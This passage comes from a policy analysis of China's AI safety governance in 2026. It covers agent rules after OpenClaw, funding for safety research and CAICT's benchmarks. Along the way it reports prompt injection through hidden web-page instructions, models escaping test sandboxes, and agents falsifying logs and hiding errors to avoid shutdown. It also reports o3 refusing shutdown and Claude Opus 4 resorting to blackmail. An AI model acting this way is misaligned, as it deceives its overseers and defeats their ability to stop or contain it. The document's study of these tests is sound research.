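Official texts on agents have moved furthest towards imposing obligations, prompted by the popularity of the agent OpenClaw. On 5 February 2026, MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database about some versions of OpenClaw, whose spread also prompted the Ministry of State Security's "lobster" manual. In March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. TC260 then drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, from installation to removal.

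TC260 later published a 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. One of the proposed standards covers testing and evaluating agents, and six of the eight are priorities for the next year or two. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about losing human control.

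In May 2026 CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They must also guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

"Operational loss of control" is a much narrower idea than an AI competing with humanity for power, and it is easier to test. It would include an agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop. An evaluator could give an agent a task, make something go wrong, order it to stop, and record whether it obeys, how long it takes and how much of the damage can be undone. Someone would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

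That decision may fall to the drafters of a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which China has begun to write. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. The appendix on agents in version 3.0 is perhaps the best available guide to what the standard will contain. According to a commentary in OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a human should approve risky operations, and operators should revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it. China has already issued a guidance document on agent identity.

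Evaluators can check controls of this kind without knowing the model's aims. The controls are appealing because even a deceptive agent can do less harm if it cannot open a bank account or reach an outside server. But an agent might pass every permissions check and still be willing to deceive its operators, and the audit would not detect that.

### Ethics review before research begins

The ethics review measures of April 2026 can apply to models that stay inside a laboratory, which the chatbot test doesn't cover. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. A draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version drops that phrase. Certain high-risk projects need a further expert review.

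This rule applies earlier in development than any other binding rule discussed so far. However, the committee reviews a proposal rather than testing a model, before anyone can know exactly what the model will be able to do. A committee could make approval conditional on later testing, but whether that happens will depend on supporting standards that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write.

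Institutions may pay an outside service centre to do the review, and CAICT is considering whether to open one. The measures bar a centre from doing both the first review and the expert review of the same activity, but they apparently still allow one institute to help write the criteria and then offer reviews under them. This gives an institute of the industry ministry a commercial interest in how the rules work, though it doesn't mean the reviews would be lax.

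### What officials said in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy head of CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five security challenges from AI. According to Global Times, they are inherent flaws in the technology, control of models, threats from agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". On control of models, she said that frontier models had bypassed sandboxes (isolated test environments) during safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems outside. On "technological hegemony", she complained about export controls and foreign test reports that she said were misleading.

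Version 3.0, which came out two weeks later under CAC's guidance, includes the same incidents, so the two texts shouldn't count as independent signs of official concern. They do suggest that the regulator had settled on a view of what happened.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an article that month that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (Sacks, 2026), an opinion piece by a China specialist at the American think tank New America, quotes him on a "cognitive war" in which hostile forces use AI to invent political rumours.

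A minister who fears American hacking tools has good reason to test China's power grid and hospitals against attack, but less reason to test whether a Chinese model resists shutdown. Wang's remarks point more towards testing the models themselves, though the incidents she described had happened at "tech giants" and she announced no new test.

Diplomacy may explain some of the language. Xi was due to visit Washington that month, and AI was on the agenda. On 15 September a foreign ministry spokesman said governments should strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and cited the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework's timing is not evidence of a diplomatic motive, because TC260 has released all three versions during the annual cybersecurity week in September.

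### Which named risks have a test

Only some of the main risks named in the frameworks have a public test method so far, which suggests that officials do not write tests for every risk they name.

| Risk | Official testing made public by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden content and discrimination | National standard with sample sizes and a pass mark |
| False statements presented as fact | CAICT has published results |
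| Agents that carry out harmful tasks | CAICT has published first results, and TC260 has proposed a testing standard |
| Help with cyberattacks | A state-affiliated think tank has tested coding models, but no national standard is known |
| Contaminated training data and hidden backdoors | A CAC official says regular professional tests are lacking |
| Help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | No national standard known; CAICT's benchmark names "dangerous domains" |
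| Deceiving testers and escaping control | No national standard known; CAICT's benchmark names deception and loss of control |
| AI that improves itself | None known |

CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026, but the test categories it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of them. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. Listing a risk in a benchmark or framework is therefore weak evidence that evaluators have tested for it.

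The upper rows contain problems that a censor, a customer or a bank would notice. The lower rows are harder to test, but Chinese researchers have published methods for some of them, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, a state-owned company, gave agents tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep running when they faced an apparent threat of shutdown. A Fudan University team has automated the process of building such test environments.

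An experiment like this would need more work before it could become a standard. The scenarios leave the agent no honest way to finish its task, so the failure rate is a poor measure of how often it would misbehave in an office. A company could reasonably object if an artificial dilemma blocked a product launch. Drafters would have to agree on scenarios, a pass mark, and how to treat a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

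They may also think the work can wait. *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low governance priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term. That was before the sandbox escapes of summer 2026. The same thinking may lie behind a September 2025 TC260 guide on responding to AI emergencies, which, according to *AI Safety in China*, does not explicitly address frontier risks. The guide came out a week after version 2.0, and the drafting of the two probably overlapped, so its drafters can hardly have been unaware of those risks.

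### Early drafts of binding rules, or signals without force

Sheehan and Singer argue for taking the frameworks seriously, partly because they expect China to turn them into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with a comparable document from its own standards agency. Some of the standards TC260 planned after version 1.0, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within about a year. Sheehan and Singer also argue that the main audience is domestic, since TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week. If so, officials and companies would read it as notice of coming rules.

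Later events give this view some support. Sacks describes a September 2026 report on frontier risks, linked to CAC, that calls for evaluation before deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, says that officials were planning a broad set of safety standards in November. It gives no timetable, so it adds only a little support.

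On the other reading, the frameworks let CAC show that it is active without committing to anything. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the regulator was no longer rushing to issue binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates. CAC will still write binding rules when it has a particular product in mind, as it has since done for AI companions. Companies respond to binding rules. Sacks found firms anxious about complying with the companion rules, and some had removed their agents from app stores. There is no comparable report of a developer withdrawing a model because of a framework.

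Wen Yuheng said on state television that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it to judge companies and that following it may win customers' trust. That would give the framework some force in practice, but TC260 has yet to publish criteria for measuring deception or weapons knowledge.

The evidence so far supports Sheehan and Singer on labelling and agents, and the sceptics on frontier risks. Two years after version 1.0 listed weapons knowledge and loss of control as risks, no national standard is known to include tests for either. Content labelling helped a regulator with a problem it already had, and OpenClaw created demand for rules on agents within weeks. Most of the loss-of-control incidents that officials cite involved American companies. Outlook India reports one case involving a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which researchers said had escaped a British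 test environment.

A comprehensive AI law could change this, and legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want one that obliges developers to assess catastrophic risks. But articles in state media in April 2026 argued that the conditions for such a law were "not ripe". The mandatory standard on agents will therefore probably show sooner whether the risks in the frameworks are becoming obligations. One of them will have if the standard tests whether agents obey an order to shut down and bars companies from selling agents that exceed a set failure rate. A standard that covers only identities, permissions and logs would leave the treatment of loss of control roughly as it was in version 1.0.

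## Who pays for safety research

The Chinese state pays for much of the country's AI safety research, through competitive grants and the laboratories it backs. Companies pay for some, and charities for very little. If no funder wants research on deception or weapons knowledge, the people who draft standards will have few methods to draw on, so funding could explain why some tests are missing.

The best public records are calls for proposals, in which a funder lists the topics it wants studied and often the sums on offer. These are good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence of what researchers then did, since applicants can often fit a question they already wanted to study under a broad heading.

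### The National Natural Science Foundation

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which sits under the science ministry, is the country's main funder of basic research. It will back more than 69,560 projects in 2026, about 31% more than the year before, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). Its largest programmes let researchers propose their own topics, so a university team could win funding to study deceptive models without any official requesting it. Only about 12% of applications to the biggest of these, the General Program, succeeded in 2025.

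NSFC also runs special calls for which it chooses the topics, so they are a better guide to official priorities. One such call, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, took applications for basic research on generative AI for five days in January 2024. One of its six topics was "values and safety alignment" for large models, meaning ways to make a model behave as people intend. NSFC wanted this work to make models more useful as well as less harmful. Another topic was automatic evaluation of a model's answers on six qualities: harmlessness, factual accuracy, usefulness, logic, following instructions and handling long documents.

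A larger call followed in November 2024, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南*. Three of its 12 topics came under the heading "AI governance and *anquan*":

- The evaluation of AI agents, alone and in groups, including their security and privacy risks and how attacks transfer from one system to another.
- The theory of "intrinsic" safety and controllability, which covers the inner workings of models, the detection and correction of abnormal behaviour, and watermarks that protect a model's copyright.
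- The recognition of AI-generated content and the alignment of models with values and ethics, including fairness and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

The second topic has the most room for work on loss of control, because a model that resists correction is behaving abnormally. But a team could also win the grant by developing a better watermark. NSFC didn't mention weapons knowledge or models that deceive their testers under any of the three topics.

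NSFC presented safety as one of several weaknesses holding back Chinese AI, along with scarce data and expensive training, and said the call was partly meant to strengthen international competitiveness. Applicants had to describe how they would validate their work on Chinese hardware and software, so a grant for safety research could also help to prove that domestic chips work.

The foundation's long-running programme on explainable AI has a similar purpose. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) states that the programme is meant to support China's "dominant position" in international scientific competition. It funds work on the theory of deep learning, on accurate models that need less labelled data, and on uses of AI in science. CSET's translation of the previous year's edition, NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), lists physical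 modelling, health research and materials science among these uses. Applicants don't have to show that their research will help safety, though some of it may well do so. For example, research into why a model gives a particular answer might one day help evaluators catch a model that hides its abilities.

The rules on who can apply matter as much as the topics. Both special calls required applicants to have a senior professional title and experience running basic research projects. NSFC also barred postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and anyone whose employer was not registered with it as a host institution. A young researcher without a senior title who wanted to study loss of control could work on someone else's grant but could not lead a project, however much money was available.

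### The national AI programme

The central government also runs a National Science and Technology Major Program on next-generation AI, which is meant to make China a world leader in AI. Its stated goals include wider use of AI in the economy, society and defence, an internationally competitive industry, and reasonably complete laws and ethical norms. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) announced one round of grants in November 2025. Another round was open by June 2026, when NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) invited the university's researchers to apply.

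The programme's office set six tasks for the 2026 round in *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), all on AI for science. Five are about scientific agents, data and computing. The sixth is a toolkit to detect and repair "scientific hallucinations", such as invented citations, explanations that contradict known mechanisms, and experiments nobody could carry out. The winning teams must detect at least 90% of false citations and cut the average rate of hallucinations in the main uses by at least 15%, without making the model worse at other things. The office plans to support up to 43 projects, including three for this task, whose teams will compete on the same problem in what Chinese funders call a "horse race".

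These tools are useful and have measurable targets, and the task covers some security problems, such as poisoned outside tools. But the same round will pay for up to 18 projects to build agents that form hypotheses and design experiments in fields including chemistry and drug discovery. A safety evaluator would want to know whether such an agent gives correct instructions to someone who wants to make a poison, while the toolkit is mostly for catching incorrect science. The office asks teams to handle at least ten new types of safety risk but doesn't name them, so a team could include misuse.

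Every project must also raise at least four yuan elsewhere for each yuan it gets from the central government, and the office encourages contributions from local governments and the market. This gives a project's other backers considerable influence over whether it goes ahead. A drug company has an obvious reason to help pay for a tool that spots invented citations, but less reason to pay for a study of whether an agent would help a poisoner. A developer worried about its reputation might fund such a study.

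### Shanghai AI Laboratory as a funder

Shanghai AI Laboratory both receives and gives out research money. In April 2025 the city's Science and Technology Commission and the laboratory issued *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), a call for basic research on large models open to organisations in the city. One of its nine technical topics was explicitly about safety risks. Projects under this topic were to develop reliable ways to recognise AI-generated text, images and other media, and to trace them to the model that made them. Another topic, on models that can trace the sources of their answers, would help evaluators indirectly.

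Several of the other topics would make AI systems more autonomous. One covers models that keep evolving by themselves in a changing environment, and another covers agents that can plan long tasks and reach "a higher level of autonomy". TC260 later listed AI that improves itself among its concerns, but none of the nine topics is about how people could supervise or stop such a system. The laboratory has its own safety programme and may do that work in-house. Its share of safety research is higher than most, but it did not use this call to fund more.

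Once a project passes review, the laboratory also negotiates with the team over the form of the results, the targets and the method of evaluation. If they can't agree, the team loses the grant. One project in each topic can then win a second round of funding, worth one million yuan for the technical topics. A researcher who depends on that second round has good reason to produce what the laboratory wants.

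The call for proposals funds outside teams. What the laboratory's staff test depends more on its own budget for salaries and computing, which is hard to infer from the call. Beijing-AISI's budget is similarly unclear. The city's industry bureau supervises the institute and may also fund it.

### How much the calls offer

| Call | Projects | Length | Public money | Topics mainly about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
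| NSFC, generative AI, January 2024 | 6 | 1 year | 3 million yuan | 1 of 6 |
| NSFC, data science and AI, November 2024 | 10–15 | 2 years | 35 million yuan | 3 of 12 |
| Shanghai, large models, April 2025 | Up to 18 | 1 year | Up to 9 million yuan | 1 of 9 |
| National AI programme, first round of 2026 | Up to 43 | 2 years | No total in the call | 1 of 6 |

The Shanghai figures cover the first phase of the technical topics. If NSFC and Shanghai split their money evenly among the topics in each call, the five safety topics in the first three rows would receive a total of about 10 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million. At least three-quarters of the topics in each call are not about safety.

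The table shows that the funders gave little money to safety research when they chose the topics themselves. It does not cover the state's total spending on AI safety, because it leaves out the national programme, ordinary NSFC grants and the budgets of institutes such as CAICT, any of which could be much larger than the amounts shown.

Funding acknowledgements, where researchers name the grants behind a paper, can link a grant to a particular experiment, but they would miss some of the money. A team that tests models on its laboratory's own computers, with staff on permanent salaries, may have no grant to name.

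### Company money

Chinese technology companies have far more to spend than these programmes. Colville's *AI Safety & Xi Jinping Thought* reports that Xiaomi said in March 2026 it would invest more than 60 billion yuan (about $8.7 billion) in AI over three years. That is nearly 6,000 times the estimate above for the five safety topics. Alibaba pledged $53 billion over three years in early 2025. A thousandth of either budget, if spent on safety, would exceed any amount in the table. Xiaomi's money is for large models, robotics and applications, and Alibaba is putting much of its own into cloud computing.

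Some companies pay for safety staff. An October 2026 briefing by Concordia AI covered a new safety department at ByteDance, among other topics. Such a department might study deceptive agents or moderate chatbots, and readers couldn't tell which from its name.

Companies also buy safety work from outsiders. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who offer to guide developers through the filing process, and more established firms that sell safety as a service. A developer that can't launch without a filing will pay for help with it, but most customers have no immediate need for research on self-replicating models.

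A third route is the "enterprise innovation" fund, which combines money from NSFC and large companies to support basic research on the "urgent needs" of industry. Projects last four years and the standard ones average about 2.6 million yuan, according to NSFC's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026). China National Petroleum Corporation, for example, wants research on the structure of plastics. An AI developer could fund university safety research in the same way, and four years is long enough for a serious programme, but the topics would probably suit the company.

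### Why independent money is scarce

In Western countries, donors fund a good deal of AI safety research that neither governments nor companies have asked for. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk in October 2026, estimates this philanthropy at $250–600 million a year and predicts that it will grow to well over $1 billion in 2027, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public. He writes that independent safety work in China has "basically no money".

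Charitable giving is much smaller in China than in the United States. Corvino puts donations to Chinese charitable organisations at about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total and individuals 22%. In the United States, individuals gave 67%, foundations 19% and companies 7%. The difference matters because a wealthy person can choose to back a strange idea, whereas a company that needs licences and goodwill from officials will probably prefer a school or a hospital. Health and education together received 62% of Chinese donations.

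The size of the sector explains only part of the gap, however. By Corvino's estimate, Western donors' spending on AI safety equals 0.04% to 0.11% of American giving. The same share of Chinese giving would be $9–23 million a year. The comparison is rough because some of the Western money comes from outside the United States. Even $9 million is more than NSFC offered for all 12 topics in its November 2024 call, and would support dozens of researchers.

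China has no general shortage of donations for science. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a report by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the research firm Yishan Data, which found that scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan in donations in 2023. That is about $2 billion, at least three times Corvino's estimate for AI safety philanthropy in the West. The report doesn't show how much of it, if any, went to AI safety. EconoTimes also cautions that none of the available figures measures what independent safety groups receive, so "basically no money" is Corvino's judgement.

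Two laws from 2016 help to explain why so little of the money goes to independent groups. One of them, the Charity Law, requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Corvino argues that officials wanted private money for health, education and poverty relief, but did not want charities to set their own agenda or become an independent source of political organisation. Article 4 now puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino presents this provision as part of the 2016 law, but EconoTimes dates it to a 2023 amendment. If EconoTimes is right, the Party made its control more explicit as AI safety was becoming a more prominent cause.

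The Overseas NGO Law limits money from abroad, and Corvino thinks it may matter more for AI safety. An American foundation that wants to support a group in Beijing has two legal routes:

1. It can register a representative office in China, under a system that the public security authorities oversee.
2. It can find an approved Chinese partner and file a temporary activity. The money must then pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately.

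A foundation that takes neither route may not carry out or finance activities in China. The second route requires a Chinese institution to put its name to the project and handle the money. A university might agree to do that for a conference on AI ethics but refuse for a new group that plans to criticise Chinese developers.

The law seems to have had a large effect on charities in general. Corvino cites researcher Shawn Shieh's finding that many Chinese non-profits once received 80–90% of their money from abroad and, in the years after the law, received 80–90% from within China. Groups working on established domestic causes could look for Chinese donors, but an AI safety group would have found very few. This is a serious problem because most donors to AI safety are outside China.

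Distrust of charities adds to the problem. Corvino cites a series of scandals, including one in 2011 that badly damaged confidence in major charities, and says donors told him privately that they feared corruption.

A government could fund independent groups itself. Canada and Germany have committed C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The Chinese funding calls described above would do little to help a new organisation like this, because they favour established institutions and senior staff.

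### Is money the main limit?

Corvino argues that the main limit is money, not ideology, partly because he met graduates in Beijing who could find no job in safety. He probably moved in circles where such graduates are common, so his experience doesn't show how many there are in the country. But a 2024 review by Concordia AI also supports his argument. It found that Chinese evaluation researchers were paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse. NSFC had not named these topics in its call that January, so at least some researchers were interested in them before NSFC asked for such work.

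Officials also show little sign of suppressing AI safety research. Concordia AI compares the capabilities and safety of 47 frontier models, including on biological risk and loss of control, and publishes the results from China in Chinese and English. It does so without apparent difficulty, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

Organisations with plenty of money also neglect frontier risks to a considerable extent, which is some evidence against Corvino's view that the main limit is money rather than conviction. Several Chinese companies signed safety commitments linked to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none had fulfilled them. Companies in other countries also complied unevenly, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to write down how it would manage the risks.

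The Cognitive Revolution gives another reason to doubt that money is enough. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research group, ranked models by how hard their safeguards are to bypass. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were the hardest, followed by Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and then Chinese models. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the reported safety gap between the US and China disappears. Google has more money than either of those companies, so a lack of money doesn't explain its lower ranking.

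Officials would probably also give reasons other than cost for their priorities, as CAICT did when it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. According to AI Safety in China, the same CAICT report said that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. An institute that holds this view would not necessarily spend a larger budget on tests for deception.

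Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, offers an explanation for that view. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and think AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself. Policymakers, who worry more about political content, dependence on chatbots and social instability, seem to agree. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. On either account, officials have convictions about AI risk, but those convictions don't lead to much spending on studying whether a Chinese model might escape control.

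Corvino's claim is more convincing for individuals than for institutions. A graduate without a salary can't study deception for long, however strongly she feels about it. A ministry or large company that could pay for the research but funds something else has made a choice. The two laws give that choice more effect by making it hard for a private donor who disagrees to pay for the work instead.

NSFC could test the claim fairly cheaply by offering another 35 million yuan, this time for research on deception, weapons knowledge and obedience to shutdown orders, and letting junior researchers apply. Many strong proposals would suggest that Corvino is right that researchers are willing to do this work. If few good teams applied, the problem would be a lack of interest or expertise, which more money alone would take years to fix.

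## Product tests and certificates from the industry ministry's institute

Companies may see little use in paying for research on deceptive models, but they can show customers a safety certificate. CAICT, the research and testing institute under MIIT, issues these certificates. Its evaluations are voluntary, unlike the compulsory test for chatbots, and cover phones and software platforms as well as models.

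### How a round works

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and runs the tests in rounds. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the procedure for the first batch of 2026. Companies register, and CAICT tests their products in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises results. CAICT finds participants through China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which it helps to run. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and judged CAICT's easily the best for regular updates.

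The 2026 round has five categories. The examples below come from Ding.

| Category | Example of a test | What a good result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Coding models | The model writes sound code and resists misuse |
| Safety of AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models | Developers can rely on the platform |
| Safety of AI applications | AI smartphones | The phone's AI features protect the user |
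| AI that improves security | Agents that automate security work | The agent is useful to a security team |
| AI infrastructure | The "autonomy rate" of AI coding | AI can do much of the coding by itself |

The last two examples seem to measure usefulness at least as much as danger. A high autonomy rate might worry someone who studies loss of control, but a software company would probably advertise it. None of the examples tests for weapons knowledge or deception.

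ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the benchmark's first version covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", while the May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations. Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, then withdrew that judgement after finding CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. In 2025 CAICT also reorganised the benchmark under five headings: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier issues.

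### Who writes the questions

CAICT built the benchmark through the alliance with more than 30 other organisations. CAICT says it has over a million test items, which cover more than 30 types of risk and use more than 20 methods of attack. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into material that the model reads. The items' broad subjects are legal and political red lines, data security and social ethics.

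CAICT's account gives these totals without explaining whether outsiders can see the test questions. Developers could train their models on public questions, but keeping the questions secret would prevent outsiders from checking whether they are hard. Some of the alliance's members also develop models. If those companies helped write the questions, their staff may know what is in the test while customers and independent researchers don't. CAICT could reduce this problem by writing a new set of questions without company help and publishing only a sample.

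A test written without the companies' engineers could easily be out of date. But a developer is more likely to suggest testing for a weakness it has already fixed than one it can't fix.

### The 2025 tests of coding models

In July 2025 CAICT evaluated 15 open-source coding models. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were GLM models from Zhipu (now called Z.AI), and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results that November in a long report on AI safety.

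CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for misuse, such as help writing malware. It asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code.

The benchmark's coding section has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages and 14 common programming functions. To build them, CAICT took code fragments from open-source projects, made risky samples out of them, and used 13 attack methods to turn the samples into malicious instructions. CAICT probably drew on this set for the July round, though its account of the set doesn't mention that round.

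CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium and two high. *AI Safety in China* gives the main results:

- When asked to write code from a description, the models gave people without expertise working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT found that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- The models refused fewer than 40% of harmful requests that used advanced prompt attacks.
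- When asked to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.
- When asked to explain code, they made mistakes, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower.

The 9.5% figure could be a share of all outputs, which would mean almost one attempt in ten produced something ready to use. It could also be a share of only the working attack code, which would put the rate at about 3.1% of attempts (0.327 × 0.095).

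Even the lower rate matters, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time at the higher rate and 27% at the lower one. These figures assume that all the models are equally weak. Some resist much better than others, so the average chance across the 15 would be somewhat lower.

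Refusals also offer limited protection in open models, which users can retrain. But code that works in a test may fail against a well-defended network. The results are good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but much weaker evidence of how much damage an amateur could do with these models.

CAICT leaves company names out of most of its published results, but the grades still show a little about Alibaba. Only four of the 15 models were in the two safest grades, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. Zhipu's four models could all have been in the safest grades or all outside them.

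### Other faults that CAICT has reported

Models also performed poorly in CAICT's hallucination tests. Language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and models that handle several kinds of media did so in more than 30%. All 15 language models tested exceeded 10%, according to ChinAI, although their rates varied widely.

CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, also tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to ChinAI, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss it. CAICT also reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to induce it to misbehave. How serious this is depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1%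 to 3% would be much less serious than one from 20% to 60%.

The November report also covers a flaw that Peking University researchers found in R1. The short prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" or a string of random characters could make the model reason endlessly. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a company's computing power. A product test ought to catch this kind of fault, which has little to do with censorship or catastrophic risk.

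### Why CAICT ranks loss of control fairly low

The November report says that people could lose control of AI. It lists two model-level frontier risks, "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. It cites AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language as an example of self-awareness. This is weak evidence, since ordinary computer programs routinely exchange data in forms people can't read.

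CAICT sets priorities using the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved. *AI Safety in China* describes how the ranking comes out:

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | In current systems | No specific example |
| Medium | Fairly low | High | Mature | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries |
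| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | Immature | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Limited | Not specified | Still at proof of concept | AI in some emerging fields |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Despite the "medium to low" label, CAICT wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for the risks of such systems.

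There is a sensible case for this ranking. CAICT writes largely for companies that need to decide what to do next, so near-term likelihood deserves considerable weight. A company with ten safety engineers can reduce data leaks this year and measure whether it has succeeded, but it would struggle to do the same for a system that doesn't exist yet.

But the method counts much the same consideration twice. If AGI is immature, it is also unlikely to cause harm soon, so a single fact lowers the risk on two of the three measures, and severity has to outweigh both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss of control has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in the next few years and would do 100,000 times as much harm as a data leak that is certain to happen. Its expected harm would be 100 times that of the leak, but CAICT's method could rank the leak higher.

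If nobody knows whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million, ranking the risk low relies on a guess. CAICT itself writes in a second report, published in January 2026, that the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. CAICT could reasonably object that a ranking shouldn't depend on a guess, but that objection also applies to a low ranking.

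The January report also cites tests in which some of the relevant behaviour has already appeared. In an experiment by the American group Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of a scenario in which it faced shutdown. The testers had designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, but the results show that evaluators needn't wait for AGI to test how a model responds to an order to stop.

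CAICT's January report describes ways to confuse a model about whether it is in training or in use, disguise a test as a routine task, and monitor a model's reasoning for signs of deception. All its examples of these methods come from foreign organisations, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. CAICT does have its own results or test sets for hallucinations and unsafe code. This difference fairly closely matches how CAICT ranks the risks.

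*AI Safety in China* finds no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the November report, and calls this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed their importance in public. The omission is harder to explain than the treatment of loss of control, which received a ranking and a reason.

### A second benchmark under the same ministry

In July 2026 another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help build a test for generative AI. The test may compete with CAICT's benchmark or complement it. According to Chen, the centre argues that existing frameworks can't meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needs a standard testing platform to help with compliance.

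The benchmark covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks. It also wants to stop "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The test will cover 31 risks in five categories. The compulsory chatbot standard also has 31 risks in five categories, so the centre very probably took its list from there. If so, a company could use the benchmark to prepare for its filing, but the benchmark would leave out the same frontier risks as the standard.

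Companies are to help build this benchmark too. Chen reports that a notice inviting applications was published on Monday and that applications were due on Tuesday. Such a short deadline would favour companies that already knew about the project.

One ministry will now have two institutes with their own safety benchmarks. Competition might improve both, particularly if one finds faults the other missed. It could also let companies choose the easier test. In January CAICT complained that results from different organisations are hard to compare because the industry has no agreed methods, datasets or measures. A second benchmark will make that problem worse unless the two institutes agree on some common questions.

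### The AI Safety Commitments

CAICT also drafted a set of promises for companies to sign, the AI Safety Commitments, and released them through the alliance in December 2024. They had 17 signatories at first and 22 by January 2026. AI Frontiers finds that the commitments closely mirror those that AI developers from several countries made at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

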